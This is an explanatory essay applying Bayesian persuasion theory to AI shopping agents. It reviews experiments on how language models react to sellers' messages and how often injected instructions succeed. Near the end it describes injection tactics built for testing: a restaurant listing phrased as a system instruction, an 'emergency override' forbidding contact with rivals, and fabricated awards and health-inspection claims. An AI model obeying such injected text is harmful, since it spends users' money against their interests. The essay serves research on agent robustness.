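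That shift helps the user only if the fifth page deserved more attention, and the rewriting gives no reason to think it did. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples, an article about robots and work gained 65.5% in visibility after the rewriting model added a claim that robotic involvement had risen 70% in a decade. The method included no strong check that such figures were true. If any page can gain visibility by adding a number, true or not, a number is no evidence that the page is reliable.

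Martinez proposes four tests for legitimate optimisation. A page's facts and qualifications must remain true, and readers must be able to verify its statistics, reviews and references. The page must inform the user without giving the model hidden commands. It must also disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. These tests rule out invented evidence and injected instructions, but a page could pass them all and still lead an agent to a worse choice. Suppose a seller tries a thousand accurate descriptions of a lamp and publishes the one that most often makes agents buy it. The user is worse off if agents given a plain description would have picked a better lamp.

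To detect that problem, a researcher would have to check whether the agent's choices suit users better or worse after the rewriting. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) partly does this by measuring the usefulness of the engine's answers as well as the rewritten page's visibility, but a generally useful answer can still recommend the wrong lamp.

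## What does the theory of persuasion say about a sender who chooses what the reader sees?

A seller who writes nothing false can still influence a purchase by choosing which facts the buyer's agent reads. Economists have worked out what happens when a careful reader takes that choice into account. They call the party who chooses the information the sender and the party who acts on it the receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can often change a receiver's decisions even when the receiver reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the sender wants.

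### States, schemes and commitment

The sender and the receiver are both uncertain about some fact, called the state and written $\omega$. They share a prior $\mu_0(\omega)$, the probability they give to each state at the start. The sender picks a signalling scheme $\pi(s \mid \omega)$, a rule that sets the probability of sending each message $s$ in each state. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message and uses Bayes' rule to reach a posterior:

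$$\mu_s(\omega) = \frac{\pi(s \mid \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \pi(s \mid \omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}$$

The receiver then takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a scheme in advance and can't alter or hide the message it produces. In their example, a prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must by law report everything the investigation finds. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, and convicts if it reaches 0.5. By designing the investigation well, the prosecutor can win a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

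### The seller's best scheme

The same numbers fit a purchasing agent. Suppose 30 of every 100 lamps are good, and the agent can't tell which ones on its own. It gains 1 by buying a good lamp, loses 1 by buying a bad one, and gets 0 if it doesn't buy. If a lamp is good with probability $p$, buying it is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so the agent buys when $p$ is at least 0.5. The seller earns the same from every sale.

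| Seller's scheme | Good lamps sold, of 30 | Bad lamps sold, of 70 | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praise every lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praise only good lamps | 30 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Praise every good lamp, and a bad one with probability 3/7 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Under the last scheme, the seller praises 60 lamps, of which 30 are good. A praised lamp is good with probability 0.5, just enough for the agent to buy it. The lamps the seller doesn't praise are all bad.

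The seller cannot sell more than 60% of the lamps under any scheme, because at least half of the lamps the agent buys must be good and only 30 in every 100 are. If the agent refused to buy a lamp with exactly a 0.5 probability of being good, the seller would praise slightly fewer bad lamps and sell just under 60%.

The wording of the praise makes no difference. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender loses nothing by using only messages that recommend an action, as long as the receiver finds each recommendation worth following. "Buy this lamp" would work as well as "this lamp lasts longest". The agent would follow it because, given the seller's rule for when to send it, the message is evidence about the lamp, not because the seller has any authority over the agent.

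Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern when a firm decides how much customers can learn from a free trial. The best trial for the firm leaves some customers sure the product isn't for them and the rest only just willing to buy. Similarly, a car salesman might frankly tell some people that a car is wrong for them because that makes the others more willing to buy. In the free-trial example, the firm captures the entire benefit that customers would otherwise get from the information.

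### Posteriors and the concave envelope

Whatever scheme the sender picks, the receiver's posteriors must average to the prior:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\mu_s = \mu_0$$

For the lamps, $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. A message that makes the agent more confident in a lamp has to be balanced by another that makes it less confident. The seller profits because the agent wouldn't have bought at 0.3, so lowering its estimate to 0 loses no sales.

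Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse: a sender can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. The scheme that does it is

$$\pi(s \mid \omega) = \frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,P(s)}{\mu_0(\omega)}$$

For praise of a bad lamp, this gives $0.5 \times 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7$, the figure in the table.

The sender can therefore choose posteriors directly. Let $\hat{v}(\mu)$ be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver's posterior is $\mu$. For the lamp seller, it is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A scheme that mixes two posteriors earns a payoff on the straight line between the two points on this graph. The best payoff available at each prior is the concave envelope $V$, the smallest concave function that never falls below $\hat{v}$, which looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. For the lamp seller,

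$$V(\mu) = \begin{cases} 2\mu & \text{if } \mu \le 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } \mu > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

so $V(0.3) = 0.6$. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when $V(\mu_0)$ is greater than $\hat{v}(\mu_0)$.

The sender does best by revealing nothing if $\hat{v}$ is concave and everything if it is convex. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbying group chooses what study to commission for a politician. If the policy the group wants depends enough on the facts, it commissions a fully revealing study, and otherwise it commissions none. This example doesn't predict that industry-funded studies will favour the industry, as they often do. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that such studies may be aimed at people who aren't fully rational, or that the sponsors can distort the results afterwards.

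Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, traces the envelope method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who advised the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s. They were studying whether American negotiators' strategy at a series of conferences might reveal information about the country's arsenal.

### Why an informed reader can't lose on average

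Under the seller's best scheme, the agent's average payoff is 0, the same as if it had never read the page. It could not have been lower. Let $a_0$ be the action a receiver would take without reading, $a_s$ the action it takes after message $s$, and $u$ its payoff. Since $a_s$ is the best action given the message,

$$E[u(a_s, \omega) \mid s] \;\ge\; E[u(a_0, \omega) \mid s]$$

Multiplying both sides by $P(s)$ and adding up over all messages gives

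$$\sum_s P(s)\,E[u(a_s, \omega) \mid s] \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,E[u(a_0, \omega) \mid s] \;=\; E[u(a_0, \omega)]$$

The left side is the reader's average payoff from reading the message, and the right side is its average payoff from not reading it. The reader can always ignore the message, so it changes its action only when it expects to gain.

This result is about averages, and half of the agent's purchases still turn out badly. It also compares reading the page with not reading it. The agent is 0.3 worse off than it would be under full disclosure.

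The proof holds only if the reader knows the scheme. If the agent wrongly believes that the seller praises only good lamps, it will buy any lamp the seller praises. The seller can then praise all 100 lamps, and the agent loses 0.4 per lamp on average. Readers who don't update by Bayes' rule can lose too, and Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that systematic harm to receivers would be a sign of limited rationality. The scheme is especially hard to know when a seller tests a thousand descriptions and publishes the most effective one, because the agent sees only that description.

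A receiver can sometimes do better by committing to a stricter rule. If the agent's developer announces that it will buy only when a lamp is good with probability $t$ or more, for any $t$ of at least 0.5, the seller's best scheme sells a share $0.3/t$ of the lamps, and the buyer's average payoff is

$$\frac{0.3}{t}(2t - 1) = 0.6 - \frac{0.3}{t}$$

Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the payoff from 0 to 0.2, and at $t = 1$ the seller has to reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that, more generally, if both sides can commit and there is one action the sender likes least, the receiver can force full disclosure by threatening to take that action whenever it is uncertain. The drawback is that an agent with a threshold of 0.75 must turn down lamps it thinks are 70% likely to be good, even when an honest source has supplied the best evidence available.

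### When can a sender commit?

The Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow also cite schools with public grading policies, researchers who register a clinical trial before it starts, and software companies that let customers try the product. An ordinary product page has no comparable safeguard, although a seller who deals with many buyers over time may follow a rule to protect their reputation.

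A sender can persuade without perfect commitment. Kamenica reviews work by Lipnowski and colleagues (2018) in which the sender can sometimes change the message after the scheme has produced it. Suppose the lamp seller can do this in a random share of cases. The seller will then praise every bad lamp in those cases, but can compensate by praising fewer bad lamps in the rest. This keeps sales at 60% if the share is at most 3/7. Above that, the seller praises so many bad lamps that praise no longer persuades the agent, and sales fall to zero.

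Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than full commitment does. The table shows how the outcome for the lamps depends on what the seller can do.

| What the seller can do | Lamps sold | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to any scheme | 60% | 0 |
| Say anything at no cost | 0% | 0 |
| Withhold a conclusive test result, but not forge one | 30% | +0.3 |
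| Design the test, then withhold its result but not forge it | 60% | 0 |
| Commit to any scheme, against an opponent who can do the same | 30% | +0.3 |

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication in which the sender can say anything, true or false, without penalty. The lamp seller wants a sale whether the lamp is good or bad, so if any message led to a purchase, the seller would use it for bad lamps too. The agent therefore learns nothing from the seller's message and doesn't buy the lamp.

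A reader can learn more of the truth from a sender when their interests partly coincide. Suppose an adviser knows the ideal brightness for a room, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The agent wants a lamp of exactly that brightness. The adviser earns slightly more from brighter lamps and would like the agent to choose one 0.1 above the ideal. The agent can't trust exact figures, because if it did, the adviser would overstate each one by 0.1.

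A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the adviser says only whether the ideal is below or above 0.3, and the agent picks the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the ideal is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. For any lower ideal, the adviser prefers 0.15, and for any higher one, 0.65, so the adviser has no reason to lie. If the adviser's bias were only 0.05, the adviser could credibly report which of three ranges contains the ideal. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser could convey nothing.

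Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium reports only which range the truth lies in. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.

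A sender and receiver with similar preferences may still fail to communicate usefully. There is always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. When the sender can commit in advance to a rule for what it reveals, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer preferences can lead it to reveal less, because less information may be enough to get the action it wants.

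Senders often face some penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between cheap talk and claims that no one can fake, where the penalty grows as the message gets further from the truth. In the lamp example, a fine for lying that is larger than the profit on a sale would be enough to make praise credible.

### Claims a seller can withhold but not forge

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal any of them, but can't misreport them. Advertising laws might prevent him from lying, or the buyer might be able to check his claims with a demonstration. Milgrom shows that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant to the purchase, and credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

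Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose lamps last one, two, three, four or five years, in equal numbers, and every seller has a certificate showing the true figure. If all the sellers stayed silent, the agent would expect a lamp to last three years. Sellers of four-year and five-year lamps would do better by showing their certificates. The remaining lamps last two years on average, so sellers of three-year lamps would show theirs too, followed by sellers of two-year lamps. In the end only sellers of one-year lamps stay silent, so the agent can infer that a silent seller's lamps last one year.

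In Milgrom's general proof, a salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full facts would. But a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either.

Silence exposes a bad product only if the buyer can tell that the seller is hiding something. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines sellers whose tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a silent seller may simply have no result to show. Suppose 60 of every 100 lamps are good, but only 30% of sellers of each kind have a conclusive result. Sellers with a good result show it and everyone else stays silent. The silent sellers have 42 good lamps and 40 bad ones, so each of their lamps is good with probability 0.51. The buyer purchases all 82, including the 40 bad ones. If every test had been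 conclusive, only sellers of bad lamps would have stayed silent, and the buyer would have known which lamps were bad.

Limited attention also lets sellers hide information. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ of $N$ facts. In equilibrium the seller reports the $k$ most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a seller with ten reviews shows the best three, the agent can infer that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, but not how bad they are. Its estimates are still right on average, though less precise.

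Unravelling also assumes that the seller already has the information. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the sender publicly chooses what to find out, and can then withhold the result but not forge it, the outcome is the same as under full commitment. The lamp seller could commission a test that passes every good lamp and 3/7 of the bad ones. The certificates would be genuine, and the agent would rightly assume that any lamp without one was bad. The seller would still sell 60% of the lamps, and the agent would gain nothing from reading the certificates. The agent would benefit only if the test failed more of the bad lamps.

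### Rival senders

Courts hear both sides of a case, and many governments restrict media ownership, partly because people expect competing sources to reveal more of the truth. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017) tested this idea in a version of their theory with several senders, which Kamenica summarises. The senders choose their schemes at the same time, each can provide any information at all, and the receiver sees every message. A set of posteriors is an equilibrium if, at each of them, no sender would gain by revealing more. On the graph, each sender's $\hat{v}$ must touch its concave envelope at every posterior the receiver might reach.

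Suppose the lamp seller faces a rival who profits whenever the agent doesn't buy the lamp. If the agent's posterior is above 0 but below 0.5, the seller gains by adding information that sometimes raises it to 0.5. If it is at least 0.5 but below 1, the rival gains by adding information that sometimes pushes it just under 0.5. One of them can therefore gain by adding information unless the posterior is 0 or 1, so the agent learns the truth about every lamp.

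If a reviewer who earns a commission on each sale replaces the rival, both senders want the same thing, so the scheme that sells 60% of the lamps is still an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, since neither sender can take back what the other reveals, but neither has any reason to prefer it. The agent benefited in the first case because the two senders' interests conflicted, and a second source's interests don't always conflict with the first's.

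For senders with any preferences, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove only that competition never produces strictly less information than collusion would. But each outcome may contain information the other lacks, and then some receivers would be better off under collusion. The result also requires every sender to be able to add any information that could feasibly come out, which a rival who can't test the seller's lamp can't do.

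*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, under some conditions each sender discloses less when others disclose more, and adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off. This is consistent with the proof that an informed reader can't lose, because that proof assumes the senders' schemes are fixed, while a new sender can change what the others choose to reveal. When concealing or falsifying information is costly instead, disclosure by one sender encourages disclosure by the others.

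### How hard is the best scheme to find?

With several products, the best scheme can be less obvious. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes an investor who wants high short-term returns and an adviser who wants good long-term ones. Each of two stocks is equally likely to have a low, moderate or high short-term return (0, slightly over 1, or 2), and only moderate stocks do well in the long term, with a return of 1. If the adviser reveals everything or nothing, the investor picks a moderate stock a third of the time. The adviser does better by recommending the moderate stock when there is exactly one and choosing at random otherwise. Withholding some information this way raises the rate to 5/9, which helps the investor in the long term. The investor still has reason to follow the recommendation, because the recommended stock's short-term return is slightly higher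 on average than the other's.

In general, the sender can find the best scheme by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums. Let $\pi(i \mid \omega)$ be the probability of recommending action $i$ in state $\omega$, and let $v$ and $u$ be the sender's and receiver's payoffs. The sender maximises

$$\sum_{\omega} \sum_i \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(i \mid \omega)\,v(i, \omega)$$

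subject to the condition that the receiver never prefers another action $j$ to the one recommended:

$$\sum_{\omega} \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(i \mid \omega)\,\big[u(i, \omega) - u(j, \omega)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

The probabilities in each state must also add up to 1.

The best scheme is hard to compute because the number of possible states grows quickly with the number of products. Eight lamps with three possible grades each have $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Dughmi and Xu showed that if the payoffs of different products are independent and follow the same distribution, an algorithm can find the best scheme in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. A simpler scheme that treats each product separately achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible payoff.

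If the products are independent but follow different distributions, calculating the sender's best payoff exactly is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting problems for which computer scientists know no efficient method and mostly expect that none exists.

That gives receivers little protection, because a sender can get close to the best payoff without calculating it exactly. Dughmi and Xu give a method that works for any distribution the sender can draw samples from. It solves the linear program on a sample of states and produces a scheme within $\epsilon$ of the best payoff, in time polynomial in the number of actions and $1/\epsilon$. However, a recommended action may be worse for the receiver than the best alternative by up to $\epsilon$, so a perfectly rational receiver might not follow it. Dughmi and Xu prove that any efficient method that relies only on samples must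 make some compromise of this kind.

Economists know less about the general form of the best scheme. According to *Persuasion and Matching*, most progress has been in the special case where both sides' payoffs are linear in the state, so only the average of the receiver's posterior matters.

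## Do language models respond to persuasion as the theory's receivers do?

The proof that an informed reader can't lose on average assumes that the reader knows the sender's signalling scheme, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the best action under its posterior. Researchers have begun to use language models as receivers, and often as senders too, and the models only partly meet each assumption.

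### Knowing the sender's scheme

A product page doesn't state how often its author praises bad products. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) supplies this kind of information by putting the sender's scheme in the receiver's prompt. Models played both sender and receiver in three textbook problems, including the prosecutor and the judge. In another of the problems, a professor recommends students to an employer, and a third of the students are strong. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, so the professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones.

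In these games, each strategy was a prompt. A search procedure repeatedly wrote new prompts for both sides and kept those that scored best against the other side's current strategies. The receiver could see the parts of the sender's prompt that shaped its messages, such as an instruction to be positive. After ten rounds, the amount the two sides could still gain by changing strategy had fallen to about 0.1, so their strategies were close to the theoretical equilibrium.

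This result reflects the search more than how models normally read. The search had tuned the receiver against one particular sender, whereas a purchasing agent meets most sellers for the first time. Hiding the scheme from the receiver also had little effect on how often the sender lied. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender's need for a good reputation can take the place of commitment. The receiver may also have adapted to the sender's habits during the search, and so did not need a description of them.

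In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the sender announced its scheme in the message itself. In one example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance the seller is lying and a 20% chance he is honest. The sender works through the probabilities in one version of the message and makes the same case in everyday language in another. Models again played both sender and receiver, and the table shows how often receivers accepted the proposal when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the sender.

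| Type of message | Both sides know the priors and payoffs | Both sides must infer them |
|---|---|---|
| Announced scheme, with calculations | 98% | 87% |
| Announced scheme, in everyday language | 83% | 96% |
| Conventional rhetoric | 56% | 86% |
| Simple conversation | 58% | 84% |

The announcement persuaded receivers, but a receiver in the theory would have little reason to believe it. Nothing holds the sender to the rate it states, so the announcement is cheap talk. A lamp seller could claim to praise only 3/7 of its bad lamps and then praise all of them. The high acceptance rates therefore suggest that models take an unknown sender's claims about its own honesty at face value.

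### Updating on the evidence

He and colleagues also tested whether receivers followed the calculations or were merely impressed by them. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and receiver, they compared correct calculations with wrong ones in the same format, and with ones whose numbers were irrelevant to the decision. A receiver that knew about Bayesian persuasion accepted 80% of proposals with correct calculations, 56% with wrong ones and 75% with irrelevant ones. A receiver without that knowledge accepted 55%, 26% and 47%.

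The receivers evidently detected some of the errors, but irrelevant arithmetic worked almost as well as correct arithmetic, so much of the effect came from the appearance of rigour. People may react similarly. One of the 25 AI researchers who compared the messages likened the calculations to a teacher working at a blackboard.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measured how much a sender model's arguments changed a receiver model's support for 475 debatable claims, drawn from existing collections of human arguments. The receiver rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7 before and after the sender argued for it. Of the seven senders tested, DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive. The table shows the average rise in support it produced in three small receivers.

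| Receiver | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

These gains look too large for Bayesian readers. Suppose each rating is a probability rounded to the nearest of seven evenly spaced steps. A Bayesian reader's posteriors average to its prior, so before rounding its average rating can't change. Rounding could lower the first rating and raise later ones by up to half a point each, so the average gain can't exceed one point, however many messages the reader sees. Mistral-7B passed that limit after one round, and all three models passed it after three.

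The calculation isn't conclusive, because support for a contentious claim isn't quite a probability, and a model that initially underrated well-supported claims could move up on average without over-reacting. But the three receivers read the same sender's arguments, and their single-round gains still differed by a factor of six, so at most one of them can have given those arguments the right weight.

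The theory also predicts that persuasion works best on an undecided receiver, because a firm opponent is hard to move and a supporter has little further to go. Cheng and You's results match this prediction only partly, not closely as they report, since gains were generally larger at both medium and high levels of initial confidence. They also asked 45 people to review 149 of the conversations, and the reviewers generally found the direction and size of the receiver's changes reasonable. This makes the models' behaviour plausible, but it doesn't rule out over-reaction, because people can find that plausible too.

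### What over-reaction costs the buyer

The lamp example shows why the size of the update matters. As before, 30 of every 100 lamps are good, and the agent gains 1 from a good lamp and loses 1 from a bad one. The seller praises every good lamp and praises a bad one with probability $q$, so praise has a likelihood ratio of $1/q$. Now let the agent raise every likelihood ratio to the power $a$ before using it:

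$$\text{posterior odds} = \frac{3}{7} \times \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{a}$$

A Bayesian reader has $a = 1$. A reader with a higher $a$ over-reacts to evidence, and one with a lower $a$ under-reacts. The agent buys when the odds are at least 1, so the seller can praise bad lamps with a probability of up to

$$q = \left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^{1/a}$$

The figures in the next table are calculated for this example, not measured from any model. The last row shows an agent that simply obeys an instruction to buy.

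| Agent | Bad lamps praised | Lamps sold | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reacts ($a = 0.5$) | 18% | 43% | +0.17 |
| Bayesian ($a = 1$) | 43% | 60% | 0 |
| Over-reacts ($a = 2$) | 65% | 76% | −0.16 |
| Obeys | Any share | 100% | −0.40 |

The over-reacting agent loses even though it knows the seller's scheme exactly. When it reads praise, it estimates a 50% chance that the lamp is good, but only about 40% of praised lamps are. The no-loss proof relies on the reader being able to ignore any message that doesn't help it. This agent can ignore messages too, but it misjudges which ones help.

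Under-reaction benefits the buyer because the seller can convince it only by praising fewer bad lamps. A strict purchasing threshold that a developer might announce in advance works the same way, and both can make the buyer reject lamps that are worth buying. Suppose an honest laboratory passes 80% of good lamps and 20% of bad ones. A Bayesian agent would buy the lamps that passed and gain 0.10 per lamp on the market. The agent with $a = 0.5$ would estimate only a 46% chance that each of those lamps is good, so it would buy none and gain nothing.

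An experimenter could estimate $a$ by telling a model the prior and the scheme, showing it a message and asking for a probability:

$$a = \frac{\ln(\text{posterior odds} / \text{prior odds})}{\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})}$$

If the seller praises 3/7 of the bad lamps, a Bayesian reader moves from 0.3 to 0.5 after reading praise. A model that moved to 0.7 would have an $a$ of 2.

### Framing

A slogan that appears on every product has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't affect a Bayesian reader. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds such wording to the theory and calls it framing. Framing changes the receiver's prior, possibly in a way that Bayes' rule wouldn't justify. The receiver then updates on later messages by Bayes' rule.

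Suppose a slogan raises the agent's starting probability from 0.3 to 0.4, although still only 30 in 100 lamps are good. The seller can then praise two-thirds of the bad lamps instead of 3/7. It sells 77% of its lamps, and the buyer loses 0.17 on average. This is about the same harm as when $a$ is 2, even though the agent makes no mistake after reading the slogan.

A seller with a fixed scheme has to choose its framing very precisely. Suppose it praises 3/7 of its bad lamps, and the agent's initial belief that a lamp is good is 0.29 rather than 0.3. Praise then raises that belief to just under the 0.5 the agent needs to buy, and sales drop from 60% to zero. A seller that could also adjust the scheme would still sell about 59%. Dütting and colleagues prove that, in general, a tiny change in the receiver's belief can make the sender's payoff jump when the scheme is fixed. Finding even an approximately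 best framing is then NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. When the sender chooses the framing and the scheme together, its payoff changes smoothly with the receiver's belief.

In one case study, a fictional maker of outdoor clothing wanted to attract fashion-conscious customers. GPT-5.2 acted as the receiver, estimating what those customers would believe after reading a slogan and product description. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 also each acted as the sender, writing and revising the text. An ordinary optimisation program calculated the best scheme for advertising and discounts. Both models' texts scored higher than the starting text, which came from the real brand Patagonia, but the scores were based on GPT-5.2's own estimates of customers' beliefs.

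To check such estimates, the researchers had 55 people read the Patagonia text and judge which kinds of product the brand was more likely to sell. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the readers' judgments, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the four kinds of product in the same order as the readers. The check used only one text, and it tested whether a model can predict human readers' judgments, not how framing affects the model's own choices.

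Dütting and colleagues point out that when the buyer is a model, the seller can query that model to find out what it believes after seeing each framing, although the seller will rarely know the buyer's exact context.

### What moves a shopping agent

The third assumption, that the reader acts on what it believes, is easiest to test when the choice requires no inference. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 still chose a more expensive one in about 9% of trials. Such mistakes were less common when the price difference was larger.

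The same researchers randomly assigned badges to products to measure the badges' effects. The table shows how each change would affect a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

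The theory explains the direction of these effects. A "Sponsored" tag reveals that the seller paid for attention, while "Overall Pick" appears to come from the shop, which has less reason to favour one seller. The badges carried no information in this experiment, but the agents couldn't know that, and relying on them could be reasonable in a real shop. The theory doesn't explain why the shop's endorsement affected one model so much more than another. With the "Overall Pick" badge, a seller could raise its price by 138% without losing sales when the shopper was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only 65% when it was GPT-4.1.

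The effect of position is harder to justify. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A preference for the top row might be a sensible guess, because shops often put better products first, but an agent that over-relied on such a guess should have stopped when told to ignore position. Telling the agents this didn't substantially reduce the effect, which also persisted when they received the products as a plain text list instead of a web page.

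Wording sometimes had large effects as well. The seller's agent that rewrote product descriptions had instructions not to invent features. Most of its rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised the office lamp's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 16.3 percentage points. A new description can legitimately change a choice by mentioning a relevant feature that the old one left out. But a reader who knew the seller had chosen the wording to increase sales would discount the new emphasis.

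*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes similar experiments in a more realistic web shop, varying prices, ratings and psychological nudges. The agents' choices again shifted substantially and predictably. Predictability matters to a seller because the sender in the theory has to know how the receiver will respond. But preferences vary between models and change with each update, which limits this predictability. Allouah and colleagues also found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others, so text that sways one popular model could redirect many users' purchases at once.

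### When more offers make the buyer worse off

In one version of the market that Bansal and colleagues built, agents for 100 buyers looking for meals could question agents for 300 restaurants. A buyer benefited only if the restaurant offered every dish and amenity on the buyer's list, and the benefit was the meal's value minus its price. When the search step supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. These agents could evidently ask useful questions and act on the answers.

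With an ordinary keyword search, giving the agents 100 results instead of three reduced buyers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The theory's receiver could not be made worse off this way, because it could ignore the extra 97 results. Most of the agents contacted only a few restaurants, but some seem to have picked worse ones from the longer list.

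Bansal and colleagues suspect that two problems reinforce each other. Conversations with unsuitable restaurants fill the context window and produce poor early offers, and agents tend to accept the first offer they receive. This bias appeared in every model and made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Persuasion theory assumes that a receiver can take in every message without effort, so the order in which messages arrive matters only if it carries information. In this market, a seller could gain more by answering quickly than by choosing what to disclose.

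### Persuasion and obedience

An agent that obeys injected instructions isn't a receiver in the theory's sense. A Bayesian agent treats a recommendation to buy only as evidence, so its effect depends on the agent's prior and on how much it would lose by a mistake. If the agent lost 3 instead of 1 on a bad lamp, a Bayesian agent would buy only lamps with at least a 75% chance of being good, and the seller could sell at most 40% of its stock. An obedient agent would still buy every lamp, and its average loss per lamp would grow from 0.4 to 1.8.

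Raising the stakes is therefore one way to tell the two apart. He and colleagues did this by multiplying the receiver's loss from accepting a bad proposal.

| Type of message | One-tenth of the loss | Original loss | Three times the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced scheme, with calculations | 99% | 96% | 31% |
| Announced scheme, in everyday language | 100% | 58% | 50% |
| Simple conversation | 98% | 15% | 12% |

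Acceptance fell as the loss grew for every type of message, so the receivers weren't simply obeying. The theory accounts less well for the announcement in everyday language. Tripling the original loss reduced its acceptance rate by only 8 percentage points, and receivers still did what the sender wanted in half of their decisions. He and colleagues think this kind of message makes receivers over-react (a high $a$), updating their beliefs so strongly that even a large possible loss doesn't deter them.

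Real attacks can combine the two routes. Some of the tactics that Bansal and colleagues designed for dishonest restaurants use false evidence, such as fake awards, invented customer numbers and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Another is a plain injection, in which the restaurant's description is written as a system instruction to choose that restaurant. The strongest version is written as an emergency override that forbids contact with rivals, and it includes a claim that health inspectors have closed one of them. Like the lamp seller's false report about an employer's purchasing policy, that claim could sway even an agent that ignored the order.

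## How often do injected instructions succeed in tests?

Resistance to injected instructions is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate for a single model can vary widely because tests measure different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.5% of the attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in a public contest succeeded, although participants beat the model at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan gave a rate of 4.7% for one strong attack attempt and 63% for a hundred. When Anthropic tested the model in its own browser extension, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time, or 1.4% with its latest safeguards switched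 on.

### What the rate depends on

The measured success rate depends partly on what counts as an attempt. In the contest, participants could watch how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648. That is 3.2% of attempts, the measure Dziemian and colleagues use, or 12.8% of submissions. In its browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, so a hostile page that the agent never opened didn't lower the rate. A user's risk also depends on how often the agent opens such pages.

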